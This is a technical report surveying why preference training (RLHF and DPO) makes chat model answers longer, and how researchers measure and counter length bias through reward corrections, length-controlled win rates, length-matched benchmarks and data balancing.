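# Training methods against length bias in preference learning: objectives, normalisation and the evidence for them

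## How preference training makes answers longer

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model, after the model has been trained on a large body of text and usually on some good answers as well. It uses comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers like this data because choosing between two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Most methods belong to one of two families. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a scoring model, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model.

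Both families tend to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter models with three preference datasets and measured the average answer length before and after, in tokens (words or pieces of words). On WebGPT, a set of open questions with human labels, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. On Stack, a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange with upvotes as labels, it rose from 203 to 257. On RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues, it rose from 59 to 94. Whether this growth is a fault depends on what the extra tokens contain, and the right remedy depends on what caused them.

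### Learning a reward from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). To turn such pairs into numbers, RLHF and DPO both normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

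$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $d$ is the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when $d = 1$.

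The reward in this model can depend on anything about an answer, including its length. If labellers pick the longer answer more often than not, a reward that rises with length will fit their choices better than a constant one, whether length caused those choices or was only correlated with whatever did.

A reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single score; $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Training minimises

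$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss is small when chosen answers score well above rejected ones.

The language model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. RLHF looks for the policy that does best on the KL-regularised objective:

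$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

The first term is the average score of answers that the policy generates for prompts from the dataset. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\,[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta > 0$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Without this term, training could move the policy towards answers on which the reward model's scores mean very little.

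The standard algorithm for this search is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that score higher than expected more probable. It clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected score.

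### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the same objective and removes the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result: for any reward $r$, the objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it is hopeless in practice, since the possible answers are far too many. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

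$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\,[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. It measures how much more probable an answer has become under the policy than it was under the reference model. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

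$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

As before, the average runs over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Training needs only a fixed dataset, so the policy never has to generate answers during it.

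### Bias, inflation and useful length

A label, reward or loss has length bias if it favours longer answers more than their content justifies. This can cause length inflation, which is growth in the policy's answer length over training. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A reward model may favour length while a high $\beta$ keeps the answers short. Answers may also grow for a good reason, for example because the model has learned to show steps that it used to skip. Singhal and colleagues allow that optimising for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more informative.

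It is hard to say how much of the longer answer's advantage in a given dataset comes from useful length. *BA-DPO* (2026) offers one estimate, using a version of DPO that learns a value for the bias during training. On the preference dataset MultiPref, counting every win of the longer answer as bias gave a value of 0.99. The learned value settled between 0.77 and 0.81 for a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and between 0.69 and 0.71 for one of 8 billion, which suggests that some of the longer answers' wins came from useful length. This estimate comes from one dataset and from the method itself, so its exact figures should not carry much weight.

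Treating all length as bias can introduce other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which Bu and colleagues (2025) applied two general remedies for length bias. Each remedy weakened the link between reward and length, but also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

Extra length that doesn't improve an answer can come from the labels, the reward model, the form of the DPO loss, or the optimisation itself. Several of these may affect the same training run.

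### Labels that favour longer answers

Singhal and colleagues found that the rule "the longer answer wins" agrees with the preference labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, where a coin toss would give 50%. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report that chosen answers are also longer on average in two other widely used datasets. Chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the TL;DR set of Reddit summaries. More recent data look similar. In work by Findeis and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, a language model applying a principle that favours longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, and 57.7% of the human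 labels in another dataset, PRISM.

These skews are small and do not by themselves establish bias. If longer answers really are better 56% of the time, the labellers have done nothing wrong. The RLCD figure is little evidence of human preferences, because RLCD generates the two answers with different prompts, one of which might call for an unhelpful reply, and takes the labels from the prompts. Model judges may also favour length more or less than human annotators do, so a skew measured in data labelled by one may not appear in data labelled by the other.

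To counter this, developers can remove pairs from the training data until longer answers no longer win more often than shorter ones, or add pairs in which length does not predict the label.

### Reward models that learn length as a shortcut

A reward model can rely on length much more than its training labels would suggest. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The correlation was strongest on WebGPT even though its labels were the least skewed toward longer answers.

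Their explanation comes from following individual pairs through training. For most pairs, the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers stayed close to zero, so the reward model never learned to tell them apart. In most of the pairs it ranked correctly by a large gap, the labeller had chosen the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always favoured a longer answer that the labeller had rejected. Length is easier to learn than quality, so even a modest preference for longer answers in the labels can come to dominate the scores.

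PPO then exploits what the reward model has learned. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band, where length could not explain the increase. These within-band increases made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure is probably higher because its answers were already close to the length limit before training. In a separate test, a reward based only on length reproduced most of PPO's gains, as scored by a simulated judge.

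All of this is from 2023. In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues examined five reward models, with 64 candidate answers to each prompt, and found far weaker correlations within a prompt, from −0.06 to 0.17. The comparison is loose because the prompts and the model that wrote the candidates were different. Pooling answers across prompts gave a larger average magnitude, 0.32, but the within-prompt correlations are the relevant ones because optimisation compares answers to the same prompt. The shortcut therefore seems to have weakened in current reward models, but it has not gone away, and even a weak correlation can have a large effect under optimisation.

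The shortcut does not require preference labels either. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) observed the same growth in answer length when models were trained by reinforcement learning against written rubrics. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

Interventions at this point change the reward. Some researchers give the reward model a separate output for length and discard that output before training the policy. Others subtract a fitted length effect from the finished scores, or let the preferred length vary with the prompt.

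### An implicit reward that sums over tokens

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but its implicit reward contains length in another way. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

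where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 over the reference model, and $\beta = 0.1$. A 400-token answer then has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times 400 \times 0.02 = 0.8$, and a 200-token answer has $0.1 \times 200 \times 0.02 = 0.4$. The per-token increase is the same for both, but under the Bradley-Terry model the gap of 0.4 gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being the better one. The shorter answer would need a log-ratio of 0.04 per token to reach 0.8.

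The example shows a possible dependence on length, which not every trained model necessarily has. If the log-ratio were −0.02 per token, the long answer would get −0.8 and the short one −0.4, so the sum would favour the short answer. Real log-ratios also vary from token to token, and training can make them smaller on average in long answers. In the DPO models that Park and colleagues trained, the implicit reward barely tracked length on answers from the preference dataset.

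Researchers disagree about whether the sum needs fixing. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces DPO's potential reliance on length to this sum. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) replaces the sum with a mean, on the ground that the summed margin grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length. With that report's setting of $\beta = 5$, both answers in the example would get a reward of 0.1. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to its own variant of DPO significantly hurt results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers. It explains that the normalised loss optimises the average reward per token at the expense of the total.

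DPO sums log-probabilities over an answer's tokens because the exact solution it is derived from concerns the probability of the whole answer. A loss that divides this sum by length no longer follows from the KL-regularised objective. Dividing also shrinks the rewards, which in effect lowers $\beta$, so a comparison that leaves $\beta$ unchanged tests two changes at once. Neither point settles which loss produces better answers, which is an empirical question.

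The interventions here alter the DPO loss by dividing by the number of tokens, counting only some of the tokens, or adding a term for the difference in length.

### Optimisation that leaves the training data behind

Preference pairs cover a limited range of answers, and optimisation pushes the policy outside it. The reward model, fitted to finite data, then has to score answers unlike any in that data, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, count among the basic approximations of RLHF. Suppose the pairs contained only answers of 50 to 150 tokens, and reward rose slightly with length over that range. The data would contain no evidence about 400-token answers, but the reward model could extend the trend to them, and the policy could learn to write answers that long.

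The exact solution given earlier shows how a small reward for length can greatly change an answer's probability. Suppose the reward contains an unearned bonus of 0.001 per token. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ every additional 100 tokens multiply an answer's relative probability by $e^{1}$, about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is $e^{2}$, about 7.4. Real rewards need not rise linearly with length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the curve for an uncorrected reward model flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

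Experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that DPO also makes answers longer, even though it never scores new answers during training. They trained models of 2.8 billion parameters on the Helpful and Harmless and TL;DR sets, where chosen answers are only about three or four tokens longer than rejected ones. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. Such a small skew in the labels makes the doubling hard to explain by label skew alone. Park and colleagues attribute it to extrapolation, because the implicit reward correlated with length on answers that the policy itself had written.

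A stronger KL term in PPO holds the policy closer to the reference model, but it shortens answers unevenly and restrains every change to the policy, including improvements. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the term's weight from 0.04 to 0.12, answers on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, but those on Stack fell only from 257 to 250, and those on RLCD rose from 94 to 97. A simulated judge preferred the new answers to those of standard PPO only 43% to 45% of the time. The loss on WebGPT may partly reflect the judge's preference for longer answers, but the Stack and RLCD answers also did worse, even though their length had barely changed.

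More selective interventions add a length penalty to the reward during reinforcement learning or exclude overlong samples from the updates. Another option is to collect comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain, so that the preference data covers the lengths the policy now produces.

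## How studies measure quality apart from length

Showing that shorter answers are still as good is harder than shortening them, since a developer can just cut answers off. For open-ended prompts, researchers usually report a win rate, which is how often a judge, now mostly another language model, prefers a model's answer to one from a fixed baseline model. If the judge favours long answers, a raw win rate doesn't reliably measure quality, because it may fall when a method removes padding and rise when a method adds it.

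Answer length can greatly distort measured quality. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in answer quality, but the same model wrote all the answers.

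Newer judges differ in how much they favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 fifty pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only fifty pairs, the two negative values could be noise. The same training method could still look better or worse depending on which of these models judged it.

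Judges reward content as well as length. In 25 other pairs, Soumik made the shorter answer by cutting off the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted GPT-4's answers three times over and found that the repeated versions won less than half of their comparisons with its ordinary answers. They argue that length raises win rates mainly because longer answers carry more information. A good correction would therefore stop rewarding padding but still reward content.

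### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, then remove the part of the prediction that comes from length. Let $z_m$ be the evaluated model's answer to instruction $x$, and $z_b$ the baseline's. The regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers $z_m$:

$$q(z_m \succ z_b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

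The Greek letters are regression coefficients, unrelated to the parameters of a policy or reward model. The first term measures the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ describes how much that difficulty affects the model's chances.

The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by $s$, the standard deviation of that difference. It then applies the tanh function, so each further increase in length adds less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gains $0.76\,\phi_{m,b}$, and a second standard deviation adds another $0.20\,\phi_{m,b}$.

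A joint regression over all 120-plus models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulty of each instruction. A separate regression for each model then estimates the remaining coefficients, so adding a new model leaves the existing scores unchanged.

To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

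The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, the length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts a 59% chance of winning, which falls to 40% when the length term is set to zero.

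The correction made AlpacaEval much less sensitive to whether a model was told to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one. The correction also changed the order of models on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while a Mistral model trained with DPO, which wrote more than twice as much, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

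Dubois and colleagues also compared their ranking of 38 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree exactly, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the bootstrap p-value for the difference was 0.07 and Arena voters may have length preferences of their own.

### Where the correction can fail

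The calculation assumes that one can remove the effect of length without changing quality. That is reasonable for padding, but less so when the extra length contains the steps of a derivation or a warning the reader needs, because an answer of the baseline's length might have no room for them. The regression also estimates the length effect from whatever differences in length happen to occur, so if a model writes its longest answers to the instructions it handles best, the length coefficient can include some of the effect of quality.

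Dubois and colleagues tested length control on an extreme case. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness. Penalising large length coefficients lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

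A milder manipulation, changing the length limit stated in the prompt, also shifts the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only this limit for a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained to obey length limits, and the win rate varied between 23% and 29%. Ordinary DPO raised the same starting model's score from 22.9% to 26.3%. A gain of three or four points between two training methods could therefore come from differences in answer length. Some of the six-point range may reflect real changes in quality, since a tighter limit can make answers worse, but the score does not separate these changes from measurement error.

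### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can compare answers of about equal length instead of correcting for length afterwards. For their AdapAlpaca benchmark, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each test answer with the reference from its own band. The paper on ODIN, a reward model with a separate length component, also compares policies at similar lengths.

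To check the benchmark, Hu and colleagues had human judges and GPT-4 compare three kinds of GPT-4 answers with the usual AlpacaEval references and with references of matched length. One of the three kinds came from a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Win rate of GPT-4's answers (%) | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
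|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues treat the gap between 10.8% and 35.2% for concise answers as a failure of length control. That seems too harsh, because people compared the answers at their actual lengths, whereas the length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal lengths. It is fairer to compare that rate with people's verdicts at matched length, and it is closer to those verdicts than the raw rate is in all three rows. However, it gets the order of the last two rows wrong, so it should not be used to choose between methods with similar scores.

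Comparing answers of matched length also helps estimate how much of DPO's apparent benefit comes from writing more. Hu and colleagues compared the open chat models TÜLU 2 before and after DPO. At 7 billion parameters, the average answer grew from 204 to 283 words, and the win rate rose by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 points at matched length. At 70 billion parameters, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. On these figures, most of the improvement remains at matched length, though a smaller share of it does in the smaller model.

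Matching references to answers by length has limitations. Rewriting a reference to fit a length band can change its quality, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and two answers in the same band can still differ by almost 200 words. Matching also cannot detect a poor choice of length. If a model answers every question in 900 words, its answers are compared only with references of 800 to 1,000 words, so it is not penalised even when 900 words is far too long.

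Studies can also state the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* set a word limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer over the limit lost automatically. This removes the advantage of writing more, but a model can then score low because it exceeds the limit rather than because its content is poor. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of the AlpacaEval prompts.

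### Human votes and known answers

Human comparisons avoid the quirks of a particular model judge, but presentation influences people too. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, added answer length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry regression behind its rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar adjustment to human votes for length, formatting and loading time. These adjustments rely on much the same assumption as length-controlled AlpacaEval, because they also hold quality fixed while changing length in the statistical model.

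Preference comparisons can also miss dangerous mistakes in answers that seem thorough. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that winning answers were systematically longer and that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

Tests with known answers are much less exposed to this problem, because a checker can mark an answer without judging how thorough it looks. However, they cover only part of what users want, and a loss of accuracy can appear on one test but not another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell and the model expressed more confidence.

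### Measuring excess length directly

None of these measures indicates how much longer an answer is than it needs to be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, approached this with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. Excess length is then

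$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max\{0,\; L_i - B_i\}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the model's answer to prompt $i$ and $B_i$ is that of the minimal answer, both in characters. For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", with 13 characters. There are 60 prompts with almost no content, such as "42" or "help", where the model should ask what the user wants or briefly acknowledge the message. Another 126 ask for a single fact and 118 for one line of code. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories.

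Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models available by the end of 2025, counting some reasoning modes separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released years earlier, had the lowest score, with 23 excess characters. GPT-5.2 had 87, Claude Opus 4.5 had 97, Gemini 3 Pro had 226, DeepSeek V3.2 had 426, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, with 1,427. GPT-5's score also depended on the type of prompt, with a median excess of 8.5 characters on factual questions and 272.5 on prompts with almost no content.

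In YapBench, newer models tended to write slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 between length and release date across 57 models. Epoch AI (2025), cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), estimated much larger growth in average output on benchmark questions, about 2.2-fold a year for non-reasoning models and fivefold for reasoning models. The two results are compatible because harder questions can justify longer outputs, and YapBench leaves out reasoning text that the provider reports separately from the answer.

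YapBench does not check correctness, so a short wrong answer gets a perfect score. Borisov and colleagues considered the factual and coding prompts too easy for this to matter much. More importantly for this report, they did not compare the same model before and after preference training, so the scores cannot show how much of the excess length that training caused.

More recent models also write at length on difficult tasks. In *Legal Research Bench* (October 2026), expert reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text consisted of headings, background law and undisputed points. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of about 0.7), but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with only about 990 words. *Legal Research Bench* attributes the correlation to more capable models happening to write more,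 not to the extra words improving accuracy.

### Four questions for every method

Since each measure misses something, a convincing result needs several of them. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to establish that its method had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or lowering quality. The evidence for each method in the following sections therefore has to answer four questions:

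1. **Did length fall?** The relevant figure is the length of answers that the trained policy writes, not how closely rewards track length on a fixed dataset.
2. **Did quality hold at equal length?** A length-controlled win rate is useful evidence here, and a comparison at matched lengths or by a second judge makes it stronger.
3. **Did task accuracy hold?** The tests should include some where the model must write out its answer, not only multiple choice.
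4. **Did anyone replicate the result?** The best case is a different group finding the same effect with other models and data.

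## Balancing and augmenting the preference data

If length bias starts with labels that favour longer answers, the most direct remedy is to change the preference pairs before training, either by removing some (balancing) or by adding others (augmentation). An experiment by Singhal and colleagues gives some reason to think the data matter. When they trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores fell with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO against it did not make answers longer. Short refusals are often harmless, so these labels probably taught the reward model to prefer shorter answers.

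The same study is a useful test case because it compared changes to the data with changes to the reward and to PPO, but it dates from 2023 and its models are old.

### What the 2023 experiments measured

All the policies were Llama models already fine-tuned on example answers. The preference data came from WebGPT (about 19,600 pairs, with answers averaging 169 tokens), Stack (100,000 pairs, averaging 236 tokens) and RLCD (40,000 pairs, averaging 45 tokens). Singhal and colleagues judged quality with a panel of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, using 500 held-out prompts per dataset. They acknowledge that the panel may favour long answers. Sampling error on 500 comparisons is also about two percentage points, so a win rate of 48% is hard to tell from 50%.

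The first section gave their estimates of how much of PPO's reward gain occurred within 20-token length bands, where length could not explain it. On WebGPT, this was only 0.02 of a total gain of 0.82. The estimates for WebGPT and Stack are shaky because PPO lengthened answers so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after training. In a second WebGPT run, a stronger KL penalty kept lengths closer together, and the share was 15%, which is still small.

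They then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens earned a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, whatever they contained. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models managed 58%, 58% and 63%.

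Two control experiments are evidence against the idea that the judge simply rewards length. On WebGPT, sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave 141-token answers that won only 48% of the time, while the formula-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL term from the formula-trained run lengthened the WebGPT answers to 167 tokens and lowered the win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL term discourages repetitive padding, so the policy can lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. If so, some of the extra length was useful. The result is still bad for the reward models, since the judge could hardly distinguish answers from policies trained on them from answers from a policy trained on a token count.

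### Changes to PPO

Before turning to the data, it helps to see how far one can get by leaving the reward model alone. Besides the stronger KL term discussed earlier, Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to PPO. One was a length penalty:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $N$ is close to the starting model's average length, and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary within a batch (not the logistic function). An answer of $N$ tokens keeps its reward, and an answer twice as long loses one standard deviation. Another change replaced long answers in the updates with other samples from the batch. The third, reward scaling, subtracted a running average from each reward and divided the result by the running standard deviation.

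The table gives the average length in tokens, then the share of comparisons won against standard PPO. It also includes the changes to the data, which the rest of this section explains. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
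| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balanced data | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Answers from other prompts added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

On WebGPT, reward scaling and leaving out long answers nearly halved answer length with no clear loss in win rate. Elsewhere, the changes to PPO either failed, barely shortened the answers, or shortened them but made them worse according to the judge. None of the changes brought length back down to the starting model's level. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model was the main source of the bias, so they examined the preference data it was trained on.

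### Length balancing

To balance the data, they grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in bins ten tokens wide. If there were more pairs where the chosen answer was about 20 tokens longer than pairs where it was about 20 tokens shorter, they randomly dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were equal. They did the same for every other gap. Always picking the longer answer is then right half the time at every gap. Given the skews reported earlier, balancing has to remove at least 11% of the pairs on WebGPT and 26% on RLCD.

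The effect on the reward models varied a lot by dataset. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, below the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the held-out pairs still favoured longer answers and the balanced model could no longer use that pattern. But accuracy so close to 50% suggests that the model had learned little apart from length. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, which is still better than always picking the longer answer.

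On RLCD, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%. So equalising how often the longer answer wins does not guarantee a reward that ignores length. One reason may be that balanced data still contains the easy pairs described earlier, in which length predicts the winner. The model may also have learned to reward something that usually comes with length, such as detail.

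Policy training also gave mixed results. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, well below even the starting model's 203, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD it wrote 82 tokens and won only 44% of the time against standard PPO. The Stack result is the best in the study, since answers became much shorter and a judge that may favour length still preferred them. However, the study capped answers at 256 tokens, and standard PPO's average on Stack was right at that cap, so most of the standard PPO answers the judge saw were probably cut off. The shorter answers may have won partly because they were complete.

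### Why balancing can remove useful information

Balancing treats the whole advantage of longer answers as bias. Its effect on the labels is easy to work out. Suppose the longer answer won a share $p_k$ of all pairs with a length gap of $k$ tokens, and $p_k$ is above one half. Randomly dropping some of those wins changes the log-odds that the longer answer wins, for any particular pair with that gap, to

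$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{balanced}} = \text{log-odds}_{\text{original}} - \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Balancing therefore has the same effect as a length penalty whose size depends on the original skew. If labellers picked the longer answer 60% of the time purely because they like length, this penalty is about right. If they were instead indifferent to length and picked the longer answer because it was better, perhaps because it included a step that the other one skipped, the penalty is too large. The longer of two equally good answers won 50% of the time in the original data but wins 40% of the time in the balanced data, so a reward model that fits the balanced data well will learn to prefer the shorter one. Some overcorrection of this sort would explain the slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack, although they are small enough to have other causes.

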